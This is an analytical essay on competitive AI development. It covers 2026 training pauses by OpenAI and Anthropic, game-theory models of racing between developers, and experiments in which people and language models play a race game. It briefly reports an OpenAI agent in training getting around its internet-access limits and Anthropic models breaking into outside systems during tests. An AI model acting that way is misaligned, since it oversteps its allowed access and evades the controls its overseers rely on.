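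After the change, a rival can no longer gain a lead just by ignoring safety problems that would have made Anthropic stop. But a careful rival also has less assurance that Anthropic would stop. The old pledge may have had most of its influence through governments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks of this kind became a foundation for AI legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Competitors that would never have copied the policy voluntarily may therefore have to follow parts of it.

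### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work six months after Anthropic gave up its pledge. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause, the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework.

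OpenAI stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold and further restricted what its research systems could access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the large run restarted on 28 August.

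On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside testers and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI paused again, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, this pause covered all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI set no end date. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

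Other developers went on releasing models throughout. The dates below come from reports by 9to5Google, 9to5Mac, AFP, Bloomberg, the Hindustan Times, iClarified and Reuters.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Meta | Muse Glimmer |
| 12 August | xAI | Grok 4.6 |
| 21 August | DeepSeek | V4 Flash, experimental version |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
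| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, for selected customers |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |

Six developers released eight models in just over seven weeks, three of them from the two developers that had paused. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after restarting its largest run.

The August releases are weak evidence about whether rivals follow a pause. Developers plan and train their models well before releasing them, so these releases mostly reflect decisions made before OpenAI's announcement. If a competitor had responded by slowing its training, its releases might not have been affected until much later. The pause was also only two weeks long, and with releases arriving almost weekly, one or two would usually fall within that time even if rivals had begun to slow down.

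Anthropic's pause also doesn't show that it was following OpenAI. In July it had disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, so both companies had their own reasons to stop. Similarly, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*), but he also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

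OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else, which contradicts the strongest version of the argument for Anthropic's policy change, that no company can stop while its competitors continue. But both were repairing faults in their own systems, and a developer whose agents break into other companies suffers much of the harm itself. A longer pause that mainly benefited outsiders would be much harder to justify to investors.

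OpenAI's threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, which doesn't depend on what rivals do, seems to have contributed to its August pause. At the same time, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contains the threshold. The new version could be stricter or looser, so competitors can't yet infer from the pause what OpenAI would do the next time a model reached the threshold.

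The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra may prove more informative than the August pause because it gives competitors time to win customers OpenAI had expected to serve. If they spend that time on extra testing, OpenAI's restraint will have improved safety somewhat beyond its own models. Other developers will have more reason to make their own restraint depend on what rivals do if competitors instead use the time to take OpenAI's customers.

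## Models of a race to be first

A small model shows how much safety rival developers might give up in order to be first. *N* firms race to build a system that earns its owner a prize. Each firm divides its effort between speed and safety, and *x* is the share it puts into speed. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the speed in the race. If it wins, its system fails with probability *x*, and then nobody gets a prize. When every rival chooses *y*, the firm's chance of collecting the prize is

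*x*(1 − *x*) / (*x* + (*N* − 1)*y*)

Suppose two firms each put 10 percent of their effort into speed, which gives each a 45 percent chance of the prize. If one raises that share to 23 percent, it finishes first about 70 percent of the time, and even after allowing for failures, its chance of the prize rises to 54 percent. Its rival's chance falls to 27 percent, so the rival speeds up too.

To find where this stops, set the derivative with respect to *x* to zero:

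(*N* − 1)*y* − 2(*N* − 1)*xy* − *x*² = 0

Identical firms end up making the same choice, so *y* equals *x*, and the equilibrium is

*x* = (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1)

| Firms | Chance that the winning system fails | Each firm's chance of the prize | The same chance if all had chosen almost no speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 5 | 44% | 11% | 20% |

As in Tullock's contest over spending, the firms could all slow down together without changing anyone's chance of winning. If they did, the winner's system would almost never fail. In this model, speed is valuable only for winning the race. If customers gained from having the system sooner, the firms would want some speed even if they acted jointly.

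### Skill, enmity and information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the competitors different abilities in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), a model that several later ones extend. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes how it works. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the best performance always wins. The winner avoids a disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

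A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar set-up, suggests that commercial firms may feel less enmity than that, because being first may not be a large advantage and a disaster might damage the wider economy they depend on.

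Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader can afford to be safer than the laggard by Δ and still stay just in front. The laggard could overtake by cutting its own safety, but this stops being worthwhile once its safety is down to 1 − *e* times the leader's, because it would then do as well to let the leader win. If *s* is the leader's safety, the two conditions give

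*s* = Δ + (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. With the same lead, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent if enmity is 0.9, and the leader takes every precaution if enmity is 0.3 or less. A close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, and more so when the teams dislike losing to each other.

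In the model, information about skill can make the race more dangerous. For example, suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and skills equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | What they do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither its own skill nor the rival's | Both take every precaution | 0% |
| Only its own skill | Each sets its safety at half its skill | 33% |
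| Both skills | The leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own skill nor its rival's has little reason to cut corners on safety, because a small gain in performance seldom changes who wins. If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams cut corners but usually lose. If both teams' skills are public, two teams that see they are evenly matched both give up almost all of their safety precautions.

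These results depend on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects the outcome. It concerns states competing for a dangerous military technology, but the structure is the same. The better performer is more likely to win but not certain to, and its advantage is larger in more decisive races. These races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner raises the chance of winning by more.

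Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals who learn that they are close race harder, while those who learn that they are far apart relax, because the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader has little to fear. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. In one simulation in the 2022 draft, with enmity at 0.9, revealing capabilities raised the risk when the draft's measure of decisiveness was above about 6 and lowered it below that. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent.

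Emery and colleagues think a race in AI would be more decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if nobody knew which methods would work. If they are right, publishing capabilities is most dangerous when all developers are using the same methods. A firm that learns its rival is close has more reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues favour a different kind of disclosure, in which companies reveal what they spend on safety. This gives a firm less reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is careful.

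Racing to the precipice also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the 2022 draft, overall safety can depend partly on the loser. This makes the race more dangerous because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and because each team can free-ride on the other's precautions. In the example above where neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, weighting the loser's precautions equally with the winner's raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 percent.

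### Whether more competitors make the race riskier

In the toy model, the chance of failure rises with the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a richer model, in which firms divide scarce resources between reaching AGI sooner and making it safer. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts more of it towards speed. AGI then arrives earlier and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

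Polborn (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player exceeds an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, each player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to the power α. A higher α increases the stronger player's advantage. Against one rival, a player that is 10 percent stronger wins 57 percent of the time when α is 3 and 95 percent when α is 30.

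The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, calculated with Polborn's formula for a prize worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe.

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

The risk is highest with two competing developers and lowest with only one. This result holds as long as each developer would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning, which seems a mild condition if the catastrophe is extinction.

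The two models give different results because they treat the danger from one firm's haste differently. In both models (with α at 1), a firm that speeds up by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points when there are two firms, 0.22 when there are three and 0.16 when there are five. In the toy model, the added danger matters only if that firm wins, which happens half, a third or a fifth of the time. The danger to the firm therefore shrinks faster than the gain, and more competitors mean more haste. In Polborn's model, a firm that goes further than the others endangers everyone whether or not it wins, and Polborn treats death as equally bad for a player however many others die. With more players, the gain shrinks but the danger hardly does.

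Polborn contributed to both papers, so the conflict comes from their assumptions rather than a difference in outlook. The toy model's assumption fits a danger that arises when the first AGI takes effect, while the assumption in his 2025 paper fits one that any developer could set off during training or testing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) allows for both patterns. In its baseline case, adding a laboratory encourages racing, because each one then counts a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has one more rival to take business from. In another case, the competitive incentive to race peaks at three laboratories and then falls.

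A merger would therefore make the race safer in one model and more dangerous in the other, unless it left only one developer. A regulator would need to know where the danger comes from before using the number of firms as a safety measure.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but that above this size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

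The toy model behaves in a similar way if failure costs every firm *k* times the value of the prize. The equilibrium then becomes

*x* = (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1 + *kN*)

With *k* at 9, the results are as follows.

| Firms | Chance of failure | Each firm's expected result, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | +5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | −25% |
| 5 | 7.4% | −48% |

The critical size here lies between two and three firms. With three, each firm would prefer that the race had never started, but none gains by leaving. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize but still loses if another firm's system fails. Its expected result falls to −56 percent of the prize, or to −43 percent once the other two slow down in response. Dziuda gives the same reason in UChicago Harris (2026), arguing that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate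 and hope to be the one that wins."

Bueno de Mesquita points out that the model offers a possible reason why the head of an AI company would ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A common rule would free the company from a race it expects to lose money on. This differs from the two explanations observers often suspect, insincerity and public spirit.

In the toy model, the prospect of a large loss slows firms down. With two firms, it cuts the chance of failure from 33 to 4.8 percent. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which firms choose when to deploy and the size of the catastrophe deters none of them. The loss affects every firm's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a firm compares deploying first with letting a rival do so. If a rival will soon deploy a system with a 10 percent chance of disaster, a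 firm faces that 10 percent whether or not it goes first. A larger loss therefore slows firms down only if they can make their own systems safer or expect their rivals to wait.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer, because a firm can spend more on safety without falling behind. Above that size, it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting computing power when there are only two or three developers could therefore raise the chance of catastrophe, although the delay might be valuable if outsiders used the time to prepare. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities.

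One firm's restraint can also help, because UChicago Harris reports that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. We can use the original toy model, without the extra loss, to work out how much this commitment is worth to the company. Suppose one of two firms makes the commitment publicly before the other chooses.

| First firm's share of effort on speed | Second firm's response | Chance of failure | First firm's chance of the prize | Second firm's chance of the prize |
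|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (no commitment) | 33% | 33% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 28% | 32% | 30% | 33.7% | 36.2% |
| 10% | 23% | 19% | 27.1% | 53.7% |

A small commitment leaves the firm that makes it slightly better off and helps its rival more, but a commitment large enough to cut the risk substantially leaves the firm worse off. The rival also has to believe the promise, and the conditional policies that developers have published leave much room for doubt. A government could provide the restraint instead. According to UChicago Harris, a publicly supported project that put safety first could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

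### Which game the developers are in

In the toy model, a firm gains by speeding up a little even if its rivals have slowed almost to a stop. Polborn's model, by contrast, is partly an assurance game. Complete recklessness by every firm is always an equilibrium, because if only one firm takes care, it lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. But a more careful equilibrium may also exist, and the firms could reach it if they trusted one another.

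*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing and rejects it. It argues that advocates overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, gives an exact condition for when the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Two sides each choose whether to build superhuman AI or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds alone and keeps control of its AI, it gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, so its expected gain from winning and its expected loss from the other side winning cancel. Whether one side builds or both do, the first to succeed loses control of its AI with probability *q*, in which case each side loses *D*.

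If the other side builds, a side that also builds expects −*qD*, while one that pauses expects −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Building is better. If the other side pauses, building alone brings (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, compared with 0 for pausing. Building is then better only if

(1 − *q*)*W* > *qD*, which means *q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and an assurance game above it, where each side would rather pause if the other does. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (*D* = 9*W*), the threshold is *W*/(10*W*), or 10 percent. If the two are equally large, it is 50 percent.

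With *W* at 10 and *D* at 90, the payoffs to one side on either side of the threshold are:

| | Chance of catastrophe 5% | Chance of catastrophe 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses alone | −14 | −26 |

The post mentions that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. On that basis, it argues that an agreement not to build is feasible in principle and that verification is the difficult part. It also notes that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, although people most often cite that fear as a reason for racing.

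Even past the threshold, pausing in the assurance game is worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the chance that the other will pause exceeds (1 − *q*)*W*/*qD*. If *D* = 9*W*, this minimum is 44 percent when the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and 90 percent when the chance of catastrophe is 11 percent. Fear of losing also raises the minimum, from 44 to 62 percent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good.

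Both sides' own estimates also have to be above the threshold. A side that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent would build even if it were certain the other would pause, and the other would then build too. A commenter on the post objected that some leaders might value winning far more than the example assumes, for instance because they expect superhuman AI to save them from ageing and death. For them, *W* could be as large as *D*.

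The post also considers only whether to build or pause, and leaves out how fast to build. In the toy model, when the loss is nine times the prize, two firms still put 4.8 percent of their effort into speed, because a firm gains more from a small increase in speed than it risks. Without enforcement, firms might therefore keep an agreement not to build at all but break an agreement to build at a moderate pace.

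In some models, each competitor chooses once or sets a single deployment date. In others, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms adjust their speed over time. Experiments test whether people behave as the models predict.

### When competition increases safety spending

Customers can lead firms to compete on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. An agency can prevent some of these accidents by paying for extra safety training.

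Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, but it doesn't bear their losses. Suppose two agencies offer fairly similar services, and each can pay $12 million to reduce its accident costs. With one set of numbers, Tsoy's formula gives the following profits in millions of dollars, with Agency A's listed first.

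| | B doesn't invest | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't invest | 57.6, 57.6 | 54.4, 59.1 |
| A invests | 59.1, 54.4 | 55.6, 55.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agency is tempted to invest in safety. The agencies end up $2 million worse off than if neither had invested, but their customers benefit, as they would in a price war.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because, in the basic model, it bears no accident costs itself and earns money from safety only by negotiating higher fees. If extra training would save its customers $100 million but bring in only $50 million more in fees, the provider would not spend $60 million on it. A mandatory minimum raises safety in the model, but a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

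Frontier developers resemble the provider more than the agencies, although many also sell chatbots directly to the public. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The mechanism depends on frequent accidents that damage the firm responsible, and customers can't compare developers' records on a disaster that has never happened.

Competition can also delay a product's launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch an AI product now or test it privately before deciding whether to launch. The first to launch gains market share, but its product may be unsafe. Launching reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it if it is unsafe.

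If the product is probably safe, the advantage of being first can push both firms to launch before they finish testing. If the risk is higher, each may prefer to wait and learn from the other's launch, so fewer firms launch than would be best for the two together. If the risk is higher still, neither launches, which is also what they would have agreed on.

According to Choi and colleagues, firms with similar technology are more likely to launch prematurely. If both firms build on the same methods, a firm whose product is safe will probably face a rival whose product is safe too, so it gains more by launching first. Fear of missing out can have the same effect, with each firm launching early only because it expects the other to. The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product, which limits how far these results apply to AGI, because learning from a rival's launch is useful only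 if everyone survives it.

Liability can correct part of the problem. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm launches at the right time for society if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefits it keeps as profit, with the rest of the benefits going to its customers. A firm that pays for a fifth of the harm but keeps half the benefits launches too early. Even with liability set correctly, two competing firms may launch too early. Governments can do little about the advantage of being first or the similarity of the technology, so Choi and colleagues think direct rules on deployment, such as those in the EU's AI Act, may be justified.

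## What people and language models do in experimental races

In models of a race, developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Experiments can test whether people behave that way when they play for real money. Researchers have run such experiments on shared resources for decades, and two studies from 2026 apply the method to a race between AI companies.

### Talk and penalties

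Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people can restrain one another without an outside authority. In groups of eight, players repeatedly divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less per token as the group put more into it. Like Hardin's herdsmen, each player had an incentive to use the shared resource more than was best for the group.

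Groups that could neither talk nor punish earned 21 percent of the most they could have gained from the shared investment. Repeated discussion raised this to 73 percent, although nothing bound the players to their promises. Groups that couldn't talk but could pay to fine one another kept only 9 percent after fees and fines. Groups that talked once and then chose to set up their own fines did best, keeping 90 percent. Groups willing to adopt fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the fines were probably not the only cause.

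### Missing a shared target

AI developers may face a sudden disaster instead of a gradual decline in what they share. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues designed a game with this kind of risk in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players receive €40 each and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, everyone keeps the money they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose it.

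This works much like an assurance game. If the other five players pay €20 each, the sixth keeps €20 by doing the same but expects to keep only €4 by paying nothing. If the others pay nothing, the sixth can't reach the target alone, so paying is pointless.

Five of the ten groups that faced the 90 percent risk reached the target. The news agency IPS reports that some players in the other groups stopped paying, hoping others would make up the difference. Nearly all groups failed when the risk was 50 or 10 percent. That is less surprising, because at 10 percent a player who pays nothing keeps €36 on average even if the group fails.

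Players in this game know exactly how much they need to pay. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg instead varied how precisely groups of ten players knew the threshold for avoiding a loss. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15.

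Cheap chips could take a group only to 100, so reaching a threshold around 150 required expensive ones. An expensive chip cost its buyer a net €0.95 and made the group slightly more likely to reach the threshold. How much that was worth to the buyer depended on how many thresholds were possible. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 20, one more chip reduced the chance of the loss by about one in twenty, which was worth €0.75. The table adds this calculation to the results reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025).

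| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of a smaller chance of loss | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15 for the chip that completes the total | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.75 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.15 | 0% |

Cooperation collapsed where another chip was worth less to the player contributing it than its cost of €0.95. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 140 to 160, the chip would still have been worth about €8 to the group. Uncertainty about the threshold had therefore turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found no such collapse when players knew the threshold but were unsure how large the loss would be.

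Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning partway through the game could help a group avoid the loss. They had 240 people play a version of Milinski's game. A quarter of them knew that the target was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the groups with an uncertain target learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others learned that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation. Fewer of the groups that received it suffered the loss, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

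The groups in these threshold experiments could announce targets and make non-binding pledges. People mostly kept their pledges when they knew the threshold. When they didn't know it, they pledged less than the group's target required and then paid less than they had pledged. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites studies that found the same problem when people took from a common pool instead of paying into one. Players took too much when they didn't know how much the pool could sustain.

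### An AI race between two people

In the experiment reported by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people recruited online played rival technology companies. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in every round:

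| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

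The table shows what players could expect to earn over a whole race if they never varied their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both choose Safe | Both choose Unsafe | One Unsafe, one Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the players have no collective-action problem. At 60 and 90 percent, these two fixed strategies form an assurance game. A player who isn't limited to either strategy could also exploit a careful rival with a single Unsafe move, which is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries a 10 percent chance of losing everything but raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99.

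### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. From the second round onwards, people chose it 56.4 percent of the time under the higher risk and 55.8 percent under the lower. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it didn't.

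Players in the 10 percent condition chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. The higher rate fits the incentives, but the comparison is weak. The researchers added this condition later, so its players took part months after most of the others, and 69 percent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. The differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics.

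People therefore responded little to a large change in risk. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han also analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest other pattern they found was that players tended to match their rival's previous choice. Among players who had just chosen Safe and whose lead or deficit was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.61). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, this raises the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to 65 percent.

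This link may exist partly because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In the registered version of the analysis, which allows for such differences between pairs, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. That version could overcorrect, because the members of a pair may have become reckless by copying each other.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. The paper's main regression lets the effect of a player's position depend on what both players did in the previous round. Combining the regression's coefficients gives the following estimates.

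| Previous round | Effect of being one step further behind on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| Player chose Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival Safe | 16% lower |
| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

The only estimate with a reported significance test is the one for two players who had both just chosen Safe. It is narrowly significant (*p* = 0.048), but not if the regression leaves out the player's first move (*p* = 0.11). A simpler version of the regression, which assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, suggests that, if anything, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

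The experiment also never had people play alone, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Some people might have chosen Unsafe just as often without a rival if the money were the same.

### Four simple strategies

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which each player follows one of four strategies:

- Always Safe
- Always Unsafe
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move
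- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move

The model works out what each strategy earns against each of the others. It then simulates a population in which players compare earnings and tend to switch to strategies that earn more. If strategies A and B earn *f*A and *f*B, a player using B adopts A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(*f*A − *f*B)))

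The parameter β sets how strongly people respond to the difference. Occasionally a player picks a strategy at random.

When β is 2, people almost always copy whoever is doing better. Always Unsafe then dominates when the maximum risk is below about 20 percent, the antisocial strategy between 20 and 60 percent, and Conditionally Safe above 60 percent. Always Safe never does well, because a rival can beat it with one Unsafe move.

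Conditionally Safe does well at high risk because it finishes just behind a rival who always chooses Unsafe, and so never faces the setback. It loses half a step in the first round, then matches the rival, and earns 16.6 points on average. A second player who always chose Unsafe would tie for the lead and expect only 6.8 points when the maximum risk is 90 percent. When the maximum is 60 percent, tying is worth 27.2 points, more than Conditionally Safe earns.

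With β at 2, the model predicts that Unsafe moves will fall from 98 percent under the 60 percent maximum to 2 percent under the 90 percent maximum. The human players showed no such drop. The best fit to their behaviour has β at 0.01, which means they barely responded to earnings. At that value, a player would copy a strategy that earned 50 points more only 62 percent of the time.

This version reproduces the rough pattern across the three conditions, but the match is weak evidence for the model. If people chose among the four strategies at random, exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe, so a model with this much randomness was likely to produce rates close to those observed. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the strategies after seeing the data. The model shows that copying could sustain unsafe play, but other explanations might fit equally well.

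### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player race, each against a copy of itself. The table compares how often they chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. It also shows how much a player's next choice depended on the rival's last choice, measured as that last choice's share of the predictive weight in a statistical model that used five facts about the race.

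| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight on the rival's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | unreliable |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

Very different behaviour could produce a similar average. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did but responded little to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival about as much as people did but chose Unsafe far less often.

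Some models also reacted to risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe under the lowest maximum risk and almost never under the highest. Its rival, a copy of the same model, did the same, so the statistical model couldn't be used to separate a response to the rival from a response to the risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time whatever the risk.

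Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while all the Claude Opus 5 races they examined fell into two. Part of this contrast comes from the design, because the human sample contained 340 different people, whereas each model's sample contained 60 records of the same model playing against itself. Together, the seven models also covered a wide range of patterns.

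Instructions strongly affected the models' choices. The researchers gave each model a description of a company's executive with one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured risk appetite had almost no relation to how they played. The two measures aren't equivalent, because the description given to the models was close to an instruction on how to play, and people received no such description.

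The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Larger models may well understand the race better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether their choices reflect a strategy or the wording of the question.

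In races with three to five players, the researchers tested only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 percent of the time at all three sizes. These results can't settle the disagreement among theorists about whether more competitors make a race riskier, because adding players also changed the earnings in each round and the length of the instructions.

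GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as long as its instructions gave it no attitude to risk. It chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the instructions described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because frequent Unsafe moves had put the leaders in front. The human data have the same problem, because players' positions also depended on their earlier choices.

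### From players to companies

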